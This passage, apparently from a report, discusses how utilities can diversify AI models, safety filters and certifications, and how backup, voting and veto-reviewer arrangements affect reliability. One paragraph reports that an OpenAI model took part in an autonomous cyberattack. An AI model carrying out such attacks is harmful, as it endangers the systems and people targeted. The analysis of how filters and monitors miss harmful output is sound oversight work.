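Sharing also makes results easier to compare. *HaloGuard 2.0* describes a review of 3,107 apparent errors by an intermediate version of its filter. Of these, 18% involved a disagreement about what counts as harmful, 19% involved wrong labels in the tests, and some involved both. When filters define harm differently, differences in their results therefore partly reflect their definitions. If water utilities used the same hazard categories, a regulator could see whether one utility's AI service gave more dangerous advice than another's.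 The utilities could agree on categories without all using the same filter.

A hosted service can correct its filter for all its customers at once, while each user of an open filter has to install the new version. But a bad correction also reaches all the hosted service's customers at once. In an early experiment, *HaloGuard 2.0*'s developers relabeled 19,033 borderline answers as safe without adding similar unsafe ones. This halved the false alarms, but the share of harmful answers the filter caught fell by 17 percentage points. If a popular hosted service had released that version, all its customers would have lost some protection at the same time. A supplier can limit this risk by releasing a new filter to a small group first, as CrowdStrike now does with its rule files.

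### Which shared parts are cheap to vary

Training data is the hardest part to vary, since even a developer who avoided the usual collections would probably still need the public web. Training a new base model is also far too expensive for most users. But it is inexpensive to choose a safety filter built on a different base model from the main model, because several filters are free. Buyers have to ask the supplier which base model each one uses, since companies may not advertise this.

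The level at which a filter blocks text is even easier to change. *Aetheria* (2025) describes how Microsoft's Azure service rates each kind of harm at 0, 2, 4 or 6 and lets the user pick the level that counts as harmful. Utilities with different settings would not all block the same borderline question about chlorine, but they would all still miss a dangerous text that Azure rated 0.

A second filter can catch some of those misses, but running two on every request costs more and may block more harmless questions. In *RealHarm*, a product that combined several detection methods caught more unsafe conversations than most but had a fairly high false alarm rate. Running the second filter on only a sample of requests costs less. If a service checked 1,000 requests a day this way and the filters disagreed on a tenth of them, its staff would have 100 cases a day to read. They would learn where the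 main filter tends to fail, except where both filters make the same mistake.

Organizations can also install updates at different times. PyPI suggests waiting a few days before installing any new version, and a three-day wait would have avoided both attacks on LiteLLM. Some update tools exempt urgent security repairs, which can't wait that long. The delay works only if somebody finds the problem in the meantime. PyPI works with researchers who scan new releases, but in March it also received 13 reports from worried users. A utility could install updates at once on a test computer that holds no real keys and wait longer on the computers that run the plant.

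Stolen keys do less damage if each one gives access only to what its program needs. The token stolen from LiteLLM's developers in October gave access to everything because nobody had restricted it. A utility could give its connecting library keys with low spending limits and no access to other systems. It could also keep a separate key and a short program for contacting one supplier directly, so its staff can still reach a model while the library is out of service.

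## How certification narrows the choice of AI models

A utility that wants models from several developers may need official approval for each one. Certification keeps out products that don't meet set requirements. It also makes approved products much cheaper to adopt than unapproved ones, so buyers tend to choose from the first few approved.

### The price of a second approval

Most of the cost of assessing a model is fixed. Evaluators have to study how it behaves and test it on rare situations whether one control centre uses it or a thousand do. Later users of the same model can rely on that assessment and pay little or nothing, but anyone who wants a different model needs a new assessment.

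Suppose an assessment costs $1 million and an electricity company already has one approved model. A second would reduce the company's expected losses by $0.4 million and those of its customers and neighbouring grids by $3 million. The total benefit would be $3.4 million, but the company would spend $1 million to save only $0.4 million, so it certifies just one model. A regulator could change this decision by paying the company a little over $0.6 million, or by requiring a second system, as nuclear regulators sometimes do.

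Companies could also share the cost of the approval. If ten of them would each save $0.4 million, they could pay $0.1 million apiece. But if any company can use the approval once it exists, each has a reason to wait for the others to pay.

The same calculation discourages the company from updating its approved model. If a new version would save the company $0.3 million before the next one comes out, a $1 million reassessment isn't worth it. The company keeps the old version, including any flaws that the developer has since fixed.

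In many schemes the supplier pays for the assessment and recovers the cost from its customers. To recover $1 million, a developer with 10,000 customers would have to charge each of them $100, while one with ten customers would have to charge each $100,000. The cost therefore keeps out small suppliers more than it stops operators from choosing a second large supplier.

### AI services in the US government's cloud program

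The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, or FedRAMP, assesses the security of cloud services so that every US agency can reuse the result. It approved little more than 350 services in 13 years, according to FedRAMP (2025), and suppliers could wait more than a year. Its requirements also led suppliers to build separate government versions of their services, which cost more and worked less well than the commercial ones.

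The program has since sped up. A new process called 20x, launched in March 2025, relies more on automated checks. MeriTalk's *FedRAMP hits 500 authorized cloud services* reports a total of 502 approved services in 2026.

FedRAMP began giving AI services priority in August 2025, but the conditions favored products that were already popular. To qualify, a service needed a recommendation from the council of federal chief information officers and demonstrated demand from more than five large agencies. FedRAMP's published list had one entry, OpenAI's ChatGPT Enterprise. FedRAMP also restricted the next stage of its 20x pilot, mainly to services that had passed the first stage and to prioritized AI products. It received 14 qualifying submissions for that stage (FedRAMP, 2026).

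The range of certified products has widened since then. *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification* (Will, 2026) gives the following counts for early November 2026, which cover all kinds of cloud product, not only AI.

| 20x certification | Products | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Class A (entry level) | 7 | |
| Class B (low), pilot | 12 | Google's Gemini for Government |
| Class C (moderate), pilot | About 14 | OpenAI's ChatGPT |
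| Class C (moderate), full | 1 | Perplexity's search and answer service |

Nearly 100 more products, including some from Anthropic, had begun the process. GSA, which runs FedRAMP, also promised in *AI in action* (2025) to let AI suppliers apply without first finding an agency to sponsor them. The sponsorship requirement had favored companies with government customers. And suppliers don't always need approval to win business. In July, the Department of Veterans Affairs told suppliers that they could win cloud contracts without already having approval, according to *VA Says FedRAMP Certification Not Required for Cloud Contract Bids* (Edwards, 2026).

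FedRAMP approves the service, not the particular model inside it. In August 2026, OpenAI offered its new GPT-5.6 models to agencies through its already approved ChatGPT service. Kelley (2026) notes in *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* that this came weeks after one of the models had taken part in an autonomous cyberattack. Because new versions don't need their own approval, agencies aren't stuck with old models. But approval is little evidence that the current model gives good advice, and it makes switching to OpenAI's next model much easier than adding another company's.

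Small suppliers can reduce the cost of certification by working with a company that specializes in approved hosting. Vannevar, which makes AI software for homeland security, obtained approval at the "high" level through a partnership with Knox Systems, as Edwards (2026) reports in *Vannevar Earns FedRAMP High Authorization for AI-Driven Tech*. Such partnerships give agencies more products to choose from, but an outage at a shared host can stop every product that runs on it. Buyers can check for some of this overlap on FedRAMP's online marketplace, which since November 2 has listed the outside services that each product uses, according to FedRAMP's change log (2026).

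It is still unclear whether agencies are converging on a few AI models. FedRAMP stopped publishing figures on the reuse of approvals in July 2026, and it admits it lacks the data to show how widely agencies use the pilot products. Even if most agencies use ChatGPT, certification might not be the reason, since most of the financial firms that Garvey and colleagues surveyed already relied on OpenAI without a list of approved products.

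### Certified encryption and smartcards

Older certification schemes are better documented. US agencies must use encryption software that has passed tests under the FIPS 140 standard. Ukrop and Peňáz (2025), in *The use of OpenSSL in Common Criteria and FIPS 140 certifications*, searched the public documents that accompany 5,049 FIPS 140 certificates. They found OpenSSL, a free encryption library, in 16% of the certificates and in about a quarter of those issued since 2017.

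A document can mention OpenSSL without the product using it, so these figures may be too high. But a count of certificates can also make the field look more varied than it is. OpenSSL (2023) offers paying customers a certificate in their own company's name for the same module, so two certificates with different names may cover identical code. OpenSSL is also popular in uncertified software, so it isn't possible to tell from these figures how much of its share comes from certification.

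Smartcards give clearer evidence of reuse. Many have certificates under Common Criteria, an international standard for the security of computer products. Most evaluations under the standard cost hundreds of thousands of euros, according to *Chain of trust* (Janovsky, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2024). A company that builds a card on a certified chip doesn't have to pay to have the chip evaluated again. It only has to show that it uses the chip as the certificate requires.

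Janovsky and colleagues traced these connections through the documents for 5,394 certified products. About 62% of the smartcard products reused another certified product, and in November 2023 the ten most widely used components affected 23% of all smartcards with valid certificates. The component with the greatest reach was an Infineon chip that 77 other products reused, directly or through another product, according to their documents. The chip came with a library containing ROCA, a flaw that let attackers work out some of the secret keys the library generated. Not all 77 products were necessarily exposed, because a product may not use the faulty part of a component. Components this widely used have generally passed demanding evaluations.

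Certification doesn't always narrow choice, since only about 3% of certified products unrelated to smartcards reused a certified component. Smartcards are built in layers, with an application on top of an operating system on top of a chip, and their makers can buy the lower layers already certified. AI services are similarly built from a base model, safety filters and hosting. If regulators start certifying those parts separately, suppliers will probably reuse the approved ones, as smartcard makers do.

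Certified components also stay in use after their certificates lapse. Some versions of a German medical network device received certificates in June 2023 even though their smartcard's certificate had been archived almost three years earlier. Such cases were rare among new certificates, but existing products typically took more than a year to stop depending on an archived component.

Encryption software shows how certification can discourage repairs. NIST's *Certificate #1747*, for an older OpenSSL module, allowed no change to the source files, so a user who corrected a flaw was no longer running the validated module. Under a policy it adopted in January 2025, FedRAMP (2025) generally prefers a repaired but unvalidated module to a validated one with a known weakness.

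Certificates can cause problems for many services at the same time. Many expired on June 30, 2022, and cloud services that used those cryptographic modules all fell out of compliance at once, according to Coalfire's *FedRAMP CSPs face new challenge*. Modules validated under the older version of FIPS 140 were due to lose their current status on September 21, 2026. Two months before that date, 285 replacement modules were under review and another 234 were in laboratory testing. FedRAMP (2026) told suppliers still waiting for a replacement to be validated that they could keep the old module or adopt the new one early, recording the risk in either case. The deadline did not affect how well the software worked, but an operator whose rules allowed only currently validated modules would have had to stop using it.

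### The European Union's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies more directly to infrastructure. It classes AI systems as high-risk when they serve as safety components in road traffic, in critical digital infrastructure or in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The provider of such a system must manage its risks, document its design, keep logs, make human oversight possible and show that it is accurate, robust and secure. The Act mentions backup plans as one way to make a system robust, but it doesn't require a second model.

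A provider must repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification", meaning a change that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. Replacing the foundation model inside a control system could easily qualify. A utility that makes such a change takes on the provider's duties, as does one that puts a general-purpose model to a high-risk use. Trying a second model could therefore bring these duties as well as a new contract.

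Two features of the Act reduce this pressure. Providers of infrastructure systems can generally carry out the assessment themselves, so they don't have to pay an outside body or wait for one. If a system keeps learning while in use, changes that the provider described in advance don't count as substantial.

Under another provision, systems already on the market when the duties begin are exempt until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must eventually comply. A private utility that installs a model just before the deadline would therefore have a legal reason not to replace it.

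An amendment in July 2026 postponed the duties to December 2, 2027 for the listed uses, which include infrastructure, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws already cover. Until the duties apply, nobody can measure the Act's effect on how many models utilities use.

### Excluding Chinese models

A government can also narrow the choice of models by restricting where they come from. On November 20, 2026, the chairs of the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on China published a joint report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). Smalley (2026) writes in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that one of the report's 12 recommendations is to bar these models from federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical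 infrastructure.

This is only a recommendation, but a narrower ban is already in force. In October the Department of Homeland Security ordered all federal civilian agencies to remove the Chinese developer DeepSeek's technology from their computer systems (Select Committee on the CCP, *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems*, 2026). The government's reasons included servers in China and the risk that sensitive data would reach the Chinese state. DeepSeek called the ban an "overstretching of the concept of national security" (Chan, *DeepSeek fires back at U.S.federal agency ban*, 2026).

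The chairs also say that Chinese models may behave differently from American ones in ways that ordinary evaluations miss. Unlike the concern about servers, this one applies even to a utility that runs a downloaded model on its own computers. The chairs also want to act early. Congress had to fund a $5 billion program to remove Chinese telephone equipment after small carriers had installed it. A model is harder to trace than a radio because companies can adapt and rename it.

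A ban would also remove some of the models that a utility could keep on its own computers as a backup. The chairs find that the United States has no open-weight alternative with competitive price and performance, which is presumably why they also recommend building one. Until one exists, a utility that wants a backup it can run itself would have to accept a weaker or more expensive model.

Excluding these models may reduce variety less than their number suggests. The chairs say that much of China's apparent progress comes from training on the outputs of American models. If so, the Chinese models have probably inherited some of the American models' mistakes, and would be less useful for checking American models than their separate origin suggests.

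A sudden ban also affects every user of a model on the same day, as an outage does, but the model doesn't come back. The chairs say that replacing a model can take months. A utility with a second approved model from another country could keep operating in the meantime, so the possibility of bans is a reason to certify more than one. The chairs' proposed AI bill of materials, which would list the components in each product, would help utilities learn in advance which of their products a ban would affect.

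### Three models examined deeply or thirty briefly

A longer list of approved models is not always safer. Evaluators are scarce, as the queue for encryption modules shows, and time spent on one model can't be spent on another. Suppose the evaluators in some industry have 30 months in total to spend, and each model has one serious flaw of its own. Each month spent on a model has a 10% chance of revealing its flaw. Each model is used by an equal share of the industry, and a flaw that nobody finds eventually causes one failure among that model's users.

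| Models approved | Months spent on each | Chance that a model keeps its flaw | Average number of failures | Operators stopped by each failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 4% | 0.04 | All |
| 3 | 10 | 35% | 1 | One in three |
| 30 | 1 | 90% | 27 | One in thirty |

The regulator should approve few models and study them closely where any single failure could kill people or expose shared secrets. The 27 small failures may be easier to tolerate than one that stops a third of the industry if operators can cover for one another.

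The table is based on the assumption that enough effort will reveal any flaw, which makes a single model look better than it is. The Infineon chip, for example, was certified even though its library contained the ROCA flaw. If evaluators would miss some flaws no matter how long they looked, approving only one model exposes every operator to those flaws.

If all the models share a flaw and evaluators tell one another what they find, 30 months of work has the same 96% chance of revealing it whether they spend that time on one model or divide it among thirty. Studying one model for longer then helps mainly with flaws found only in that model and flaws that appear only after long study.

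A regulator should reject weak models even if only one model remains, because a poor second model can cause more failures than it prevents.

### Making a second model cheaper to approve

Evaluators can often reuse part of one model's assessment for another. For the electricity company, the reusable part might include a simulator of its grid and a collection of past emergencies with agreed correct responses. If this material accounts for $0.7 million of the $1 million assessment, assessing a second model costs only $0.3 million. Having the second model saves the company $0.4 million, so it would now pay for the assessment without a subsidy.

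In January 2026 FedRAMP proposed a similar shortcut, a temporary path to its lowest level for services that had already passed certain other security assessments, according to Mondaq's *FedRAMP issues final proposed changes to cloud authorization process*. Reused tests that miss a flaw in one AI model will probably miss it in the next, and developers may train their models on tests that become public. Evaluators would need to keep some test cases secret and replace them regularly.

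Regulators can also approve changes before they happen. In the United States, a maker of medical devices can submit a plan that describes future changes and how it will test them, and then make those changes without a new application. Similarly, FedRAMP's 2025 policy on encryption lets suppliers install updates to a validated module immediately, provided that they submit each major new version for validation within six months. A utility could ask for permission to switch between two named models whenever the incoming one passes a fixed set of tests. The regulator would have to choose those tests carefully, because a new version of an AI model can behave differently in situations the tests don't cover.

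With mutual recognition, one authority accepts another's certificates, so a supplier pays for one assessment instead of several and can afford to enter more markets. Common Criteria works this way, but its national authorities are not equally strict. Germany and the Netherlands require a fresh evaluation of the oldest component in a layered product every 18 months. Janovsky and colleagues found that 1% of Dutch products and 23% of German ones broke this rule. In Spain, 57% would have broken it. An AI model that a lenient authority approves by mistake can therefore enter every participating country.

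The most ambitious change would be for regulators to approve a function instead of a product. They would specify what the system has to do and which tests it must pass, and the operator could use any model that passes. Encryption software already separates the part that needs approval from the rest. OpenSSL (2025) says its validated module works with six successive versions of the library around it, so users can update the library without waiting for a new certificate.

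A water plant could do something similar with a simple device that rejects any chlorine dose outside a safe range. The regulator would certify the device thoroughly and require less of the models that recommend doses within that range, so the plant could add or replace a model at little cost. Every plant with the same device would share its flaws, but the device only compares two numbers, so evaluators can examine it far more completely than a foundation model. The method suits decisions whose safe limits are known in advance. It would help the electricity company less, because whether a line is safe to disconnect depends on the state of the rest of the grid at that moment.

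## How the arrangement of components decides whether diversity helps

A device that blocks unsafe chlorine doses can make a water plant both safer and less reliable. If the model recommends a dangerous dose one time in 100, and the device independently misses one dangerous dose in 100, a dangerous dose reaches the water one time in 10,000. But automatic dosing continues only while both the model and the device work. If each also breaks down 1% of the time, staff have to dose the water by hand about 2% of the time, twice as often as without the device.

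### Three components, four arrangements

The table gives the chance of failure for a system of three components that each fail 1% of the time. In the middle column, a tenth of each component's failures come from a cause that makes all three fail together.

| Arrangement | Independent failures | A tenth of failures shared | All failures shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| One working component is enough | 0.0001% | 0.1% | 1% |
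| A majority decides | 0.03% | 0.12% | 1% |
| All must work, or a breach of any one opens the whole | 3% | 2.8% | 1% |
| All must agree: a wrong answer gets through | At most 0.0001% | At most 0.1% | 1% |
| All must agree: the system stops | 3% | 2.7% | Never |

Diversity helps most when one working component is enough, and it does harm when all must work. Three copies with the same flaws fail on the same occasions, so a system that needs all three fails no more often than a single copy would. If the three components are different, they fail on different occasions, and each failure stops the system.

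If a system acts only when all its components give the same answer, diversity makes it stop when one of them is wrong. Three identical copies agree even when they are wrong, so nobody notices the error. *Diversity Based Detection of Security Anomalies* notes that comparing different components can, in the best case, reveal even an attack that nobody has seen before, because the defender only has to know that healthy components respond alike.

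If a tenth of component failures have a common cause, a system that needs only one working component becomes a thousand times as likely to fail, but the risk changes little for a system that needs all its components. A hidden common cause is therefore most dangerous for operators who rely on backups.

The same components can also be arranged differently for different threats. Littlewood and Strigini use the internet's 13 root name servers as an example. Against floods and fires, one surviving server is enough, and distant servers are very unlikely to go down together. An attacker who has to guess a separate password for each server needs about 13 times the effort. If all 13 run the same software, a back door in it takes little more effort to use 13 times than once, so different software helps. But if corrupting one server can subvert the whole set, an attacker needs only the weakest of the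 13, and each additional kind of software is another place to look for a weakness.

Securosis' *Thoughts on Diversity and False Diversity* describes the same problem in web applications. Developers often build one application from several languages and frameworks, and a vulnerability in any of them can generally expose the whole application. Running different operating systems on separate desktops does give protection, because a vulnerability in one doesn't expose the others.

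### Combined security products

Security products provide some of the best measurements of these effects, because researchers can run many of them on the same attacks. In *Diversity for Security*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) tested 32 antivirus products on 1,599 malicious files every day for up to 30 days. No single product caught every file every day. The researchers then dropped the six worst products and examined combinations of the other 26, counting a file as caught if any product in the combination recognized it. Of the 325 possible pairs, 80 (25%) caught every file every day, as did 1,353 of the 2,600 groups of three (52%).

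These figures show only the benefit, because the researchers tested no harmless files and so could not count false alarms. The service they used also shared the files with the antivirus companies, which probably improved detection on later days.

Algaith, Elia and colleagues (2017), in *Diversity with Intrusion Detection Systems*, measured both missed attacks and false alarms. They set up four products in nine configurations and tested the 36 possible pairs on 457 successful attacks against three web applications and 222 harmless actions. When an alarm from either member of a pair counted, pairs detected about 60% more attacks than single products on average, but were about 10% worse at ignoring harmless actions. When both had to raise the alarm, the result was roughly the reverse.

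Pairs that watched different parts of the system did best. GreenSQL, which monitors traffic to the database, caught every attack on one application and 63% on a second. Snort, which monitors the network, used custom rules and caught half of the attacks on the first and all of those on the second. Neither raised a false alarm, so together they would have caught every attack on both applications without any false alarms. On the third application they caught 12% and 59%, so the pair could catch at most 71%. The data are from 2010 and cover one type of attack, generated by a tool, so the percentages may not apply to current products.

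A buyer can't find such a pair from average scores. Littlewood and Strigini recommend measuring each product separately on each type of attack. Imagine that half of all attacks use stolen passwords and half use malicious files, and that three products miss these shares of them:

| Product | Stolen passwords | Malicious files | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 50% | 30% |
| B | 50% | 10% | 30% |
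| C | 8% | 48% | 28% |

If the products' misses are independent within each type of attack, a company that already owns A would catch more attacks by adding B than by adding C, even though C has the best overall score. A and B together would miss 5% of attacks, while A and C would miss 12.4%. Even without independence, A and B can't miss more than 10%, whatever mix of the two types the attackers choose, because for each type, one of the two products misses only 10%.

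The benefit can disappear if the products' results are combined by vote. In *Finding SQL Injection and Cross Site Scripting Vulnerabilities*, Algaith, Nunes and colleagues (2018) studied five scanners that search program code for security flaws. The table gives the results for three of them on one kind of flaw, in add-ons for the website software WordPress.

| Rule for raising an alarm | Flawed lines found | Sound lines flagged |
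|---|---|---|
| The best scanner alone | 59% | 0.9% |
| Any of the three | 90% | 2.4% |
| A majority | 19% | 0.1% |
| All three | 1% | None |

The other two scanners individually found only 28% and 24% of the flaws, but many of these were flaws the best scanner had missed. A majority vote discards those findings because only one scanner reports them.

If the three scanners had missed flaws independently, they would have jointly missed 23% of the known flaws. They actually jointly missed 10%, which looks like the negative covariance that Littlewood and Miller had shown to be possible. But the true share is probably higher, because the researchers built their list of known flaws partly from what scanners had found. A flaw that every scanner missed could be on the list only if a public database already contained it.

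False alarms also matter more when real problems are rare. In this test about one line in ten was flawed, so roughly four-fifths of the alarms under the "any" rule were real. If one line in 1,000 were flawed, the same scanners would raise about 27 false alarms for every real one.

### When failures spread

When failures spread from one component to another, how the components are connected matters as much as how many kinds there are. Imagine a network in which each infected computer contacts eight others and infects a fifth of those that share its flaw. If all the computers share the flaw, each infected one infects 1.6 others on average, and the infection grows. If half the computers are of a different kind without the flaw, and the two kinds are evenly mixed, each infected one infects 0.8 others on average, and an outbreak infects about five computers on average before it ends.

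Cutting the contacts from eight to four has the same effect without a second kind of computer. But two kinds give much less protection if each department buys only one kind. An infected computer's contacts are then mostly of its own kind, so the infection can still spread throughout the department.

Mixing two kinds of component evenly is a disadvantage when a failure occurs only where the two kinds connect. In the routing disturbance of May 2025, connections closed between routers that passed on a corrupt message and routers that rejected it. Mixing these routers more evenly creates more connections between the two kinds.

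### The earlier cases compared

| Case | Arrangement | Effect of variety |
|---|---|---|
| Root name servers during an outage | One working server is enough | Large benefit |
| Flight computers in the A320 and 777 | One is enough, once a comparison stops a faulty one | An error in a varied part can't stop every computer |
| Nuclear protection system with a backup | Either can shut down the reactor | Fewer missed shutdowns, more false ones |
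| Separately written programs | A majority decides | Protects against one bad program, less against a common error |
| Ethereum | Two-thirds of the stake decides | Works while each program's share stays below the thresholds |
| Bitcoin | All nodes must agree | Reveals errors but can split the ledger |
| Two connecting libraries that hold the same access keys | A breach of either exposes the keys | Harm |
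| Corn, rice and computer worms | Failure spreads within one kind | Slower or smaller spread |
| Internet routers | Failure can pass between kinds | Helped some networks and hurt others |
| CrowdStrike's customers, the A320 fleet, banks and utilities | Each user relies on its own system | Smaller failures, but no fewer of them |

The last row works like the example of a hundred operators, because nobody takes over a failed user's work. Certification limits how many kinds a buyer can choose from, so it affects all of the arrangements, although it isn't one itself.

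### Five roles for a second AI model

An electricity company that keeps a second model as a backup needs only one of the two to work. If each fails 1% of the time and the failures are independent, both fail together once in 10,000 times. But the backup helps only if staff notice that the main model has failed, and a wrong forecast may be less obvious than a lost connection. If they notice nine failures in ten, the company is left with about 11 failures in 10,000, and a better backup would hardly reduce that number because ten of them are failures nobody noticed.

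Some companies use a router, which picks a model for each question. Chen tested four routers with 15 models. Perfect choices would have given 96.7% correct answers, compared with 92.3% for the best single model. The most successful router achieved only about a tenth of that gain, and its improvement could have been due to chance. One router, itself a language model, picked the best overall model for every question.

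In the second role, a model votes alongside at least two others. In *More Agents, More Reliable?*, Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) had three models each read official web pages and list the hazard statements for nine chemicals, ten times per chemical. On the chemicals with more than one hazard statement, GPT-5-mini failed none of its 70 attempts, Gemini 2.5 Flash failed 7 of 69, and a small Qwen model failed 30 of 70. The majority vote failed 1 of 70.

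The vote did not beat the best model, but a company that chose one of the three models at random would have had an average failure rate of about 18%. Voting is therefore most useful to a buyer who can't tell which model is best. The test covered only nine chemicals, which is too few to show whether the vote or GPT-5-mini is more reliable in the long run.

Chen's results also suggest that models in a vote should be about equally accurate. Across all 455 groups of three from the 15 models, a majority vote was on average 10 percentage points less accurate than the group's best member on a hard test, and 2 points less accurate on an easier one. When Chen matched the models for accuracy, a vote among three different models was about 2.7 points more accurate than a vote among three answers from the best one.

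A second model can also act as a reviewer with a veto, so that nothing happens unless both models approve. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 programs, tutorials and scripts that Claude Opus 4.6 had written. Two fresh reviews by Opus 4.6 together found 64 of the errors. One review by Opus 4.6 and one by GPT-5.4 together found 85, compared with about 96 if their misses had been independent.

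Part of the improvement may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer rather than a different model. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82, a difference that could be due to chance. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a weaker model from another company, found fewer errors per review than Claude did when reviewing its own work. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) similarly describes the independence gained from a panel of different AI judges as real but partial.

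If a reviewer has a veto, each of its false alarms also stops the work. Fewer than a third of GPT-5.4's objections matched a planted error, though some of the others may have been real defects. About 9% of the false alarms from the non-Claude reviewers reflected the reviewer's own assumptions, and most of these were claims that some feature or tool didn't exist. A model with outdated knowledge might similarly veto a correct instruction for a new type of pump.

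Suppose 1% of a model's decisions are wrong, and a reviewer blocks half of the wrong ones and 5% of the right ones. Out of 10,000 decisions, the reviewer prevents 50 errors and blocks 495 correct actions. That may be acceptable for a change to next month's maintenance schedule, which can wait for a person to check it, but not for a decision needed within seconds.

A model that works as one step in a chain must be right every time, unless a later step corrects it. If *n* steps each fail independently with probability *p*, the chance that at least one fails is

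P(at least one fails) = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If a process needs all five of its steps to succeed, and each step independently fails 1% of the time, the process fails 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 4.9%, of the time. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) derives this formula but notes that models from one family often share biases, so their failures may not be independent. Using a different model at each step doesn't lower the process's failure rate, and may raise it if copies of one model would have failed on the same inputs.

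A different model is more useful as a check between steps than at the end. *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026), a study of financial analysis, found that 60.7% of errors survived a chain with no checks and 58.4% survived when the only check came at the end. By that point, earlier steps had removed the information needed to check the original claim. Tunctürk and colleagues point out that running three copies of the last step doesn't solve this either, because all three receive the same wrong input.

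Finally, the second model can be an agent with its own access to equipment. If taking over any one agent lets an attacker disconnect power lines, the attacker is up to three times as likely to succeed against three different agents as against three copies of one agent. A company can avoid most of this extra risk by letting the additional models read data and raise objections but not control anything.

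Real systems often combine several of these roles. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) lists as an open problem the question of when such systems are more reliable than their parts.

### What different models still share

Models from different developers usually receive the same instructions from the company that uses them. If an electricity company's instructions give the wrong safe limit for a power line, three models can follow them correctly and vote unanimously for a dangerous action. The models may also read the same sensors and documents.

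They share the voter too. If it fails with probability *v*, then

P(system fails) = *v* + (1 − *v*) × P(majority fails)

With three independent components that each fail 1% of the time, a voter that fails 0.1% of the time raises the system's failure rate from 0.03% to 0.13%. Using five components would lower that only to 0.10%. For the chemical task, Tunctürk and colleagues calculated that a voter with a 5% failure rate would largely erase the vote's advantage over the middle model.

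A backup likewise depends on the switch that activates it. According to Lala and Harper, the Space Shuttle's designers duplicated the manual switch that gave control to the fifth, backup computer. They also required that the backup not reduce the main computers' reliability or add to crew training.

That last condition matters for AI because the same staff usually supervise every model. Staff who must learn several sets of controls may make mistakes with all of them. If a reviewing model raises ten false alarms for every real one, they may start overriding it habitually, and the system then loses the protection that model was meant to add.

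### Common rules for different systems

Operators who use different models can keep some benefits of standardization if the models share interfaces, tests and a system for reporting incidents. A common interface makes it easier to replace a failed model and to compare the models' outputs.

Running the same tests on every model shows whether a second model is worth buying. By Chen's argument, a vote or a router can improve on the best model's accuracy by at most the share of questions that the best model gets wrong and at least one other model gets right. If the best model fails 5% of a utility's test cases, including 4% that every other available model also fails, choosing among their answers can add at most one percentage point. The utility can find this out before it pays for a router. If the results also list failures by type, as Littlewood and Strigini recommend for security products,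 the utility can look for a model that does well on the types of cases its current model tends to fail.

Utilities that use different AI models learn less from each other's failures, but sharing incident reports recovers some of that learning. If one utility's model misreads an unusual pattern of sensor data, the developers of other models can test theirs on that pattern the same day. These tests find flaws that several models share, but not a flaw that is unique to one model and hasn't yet shown up in an incident.

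Each of these common parts has its own risks. An interface can limit variety by prescribing how a program must work, as the specification for the UCLA experiment did. It also can't guarantee that a message is right. *Maat* (2026), which proposes checks on what AI agents pass to one another, warns that a correctly formatted message can still contain a wrong price or payment. Similarly, a chlorine dose ten times too high may fit the format.

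Sharing a published description of an interface is safer than sharing a single program that implements it. Attackers who compromised LiteLLM could steal the keys of everyone who installed it, whereas a written standard holds no keys and can't crash. A mistake in the standard or a gap in the tests can still affect every product.

Even with common rules, somebody still has to buy the second system, maintain it and practise using it. A utility that skips this work to save money may find during an emergency that its backup fits the interface but no longer works.
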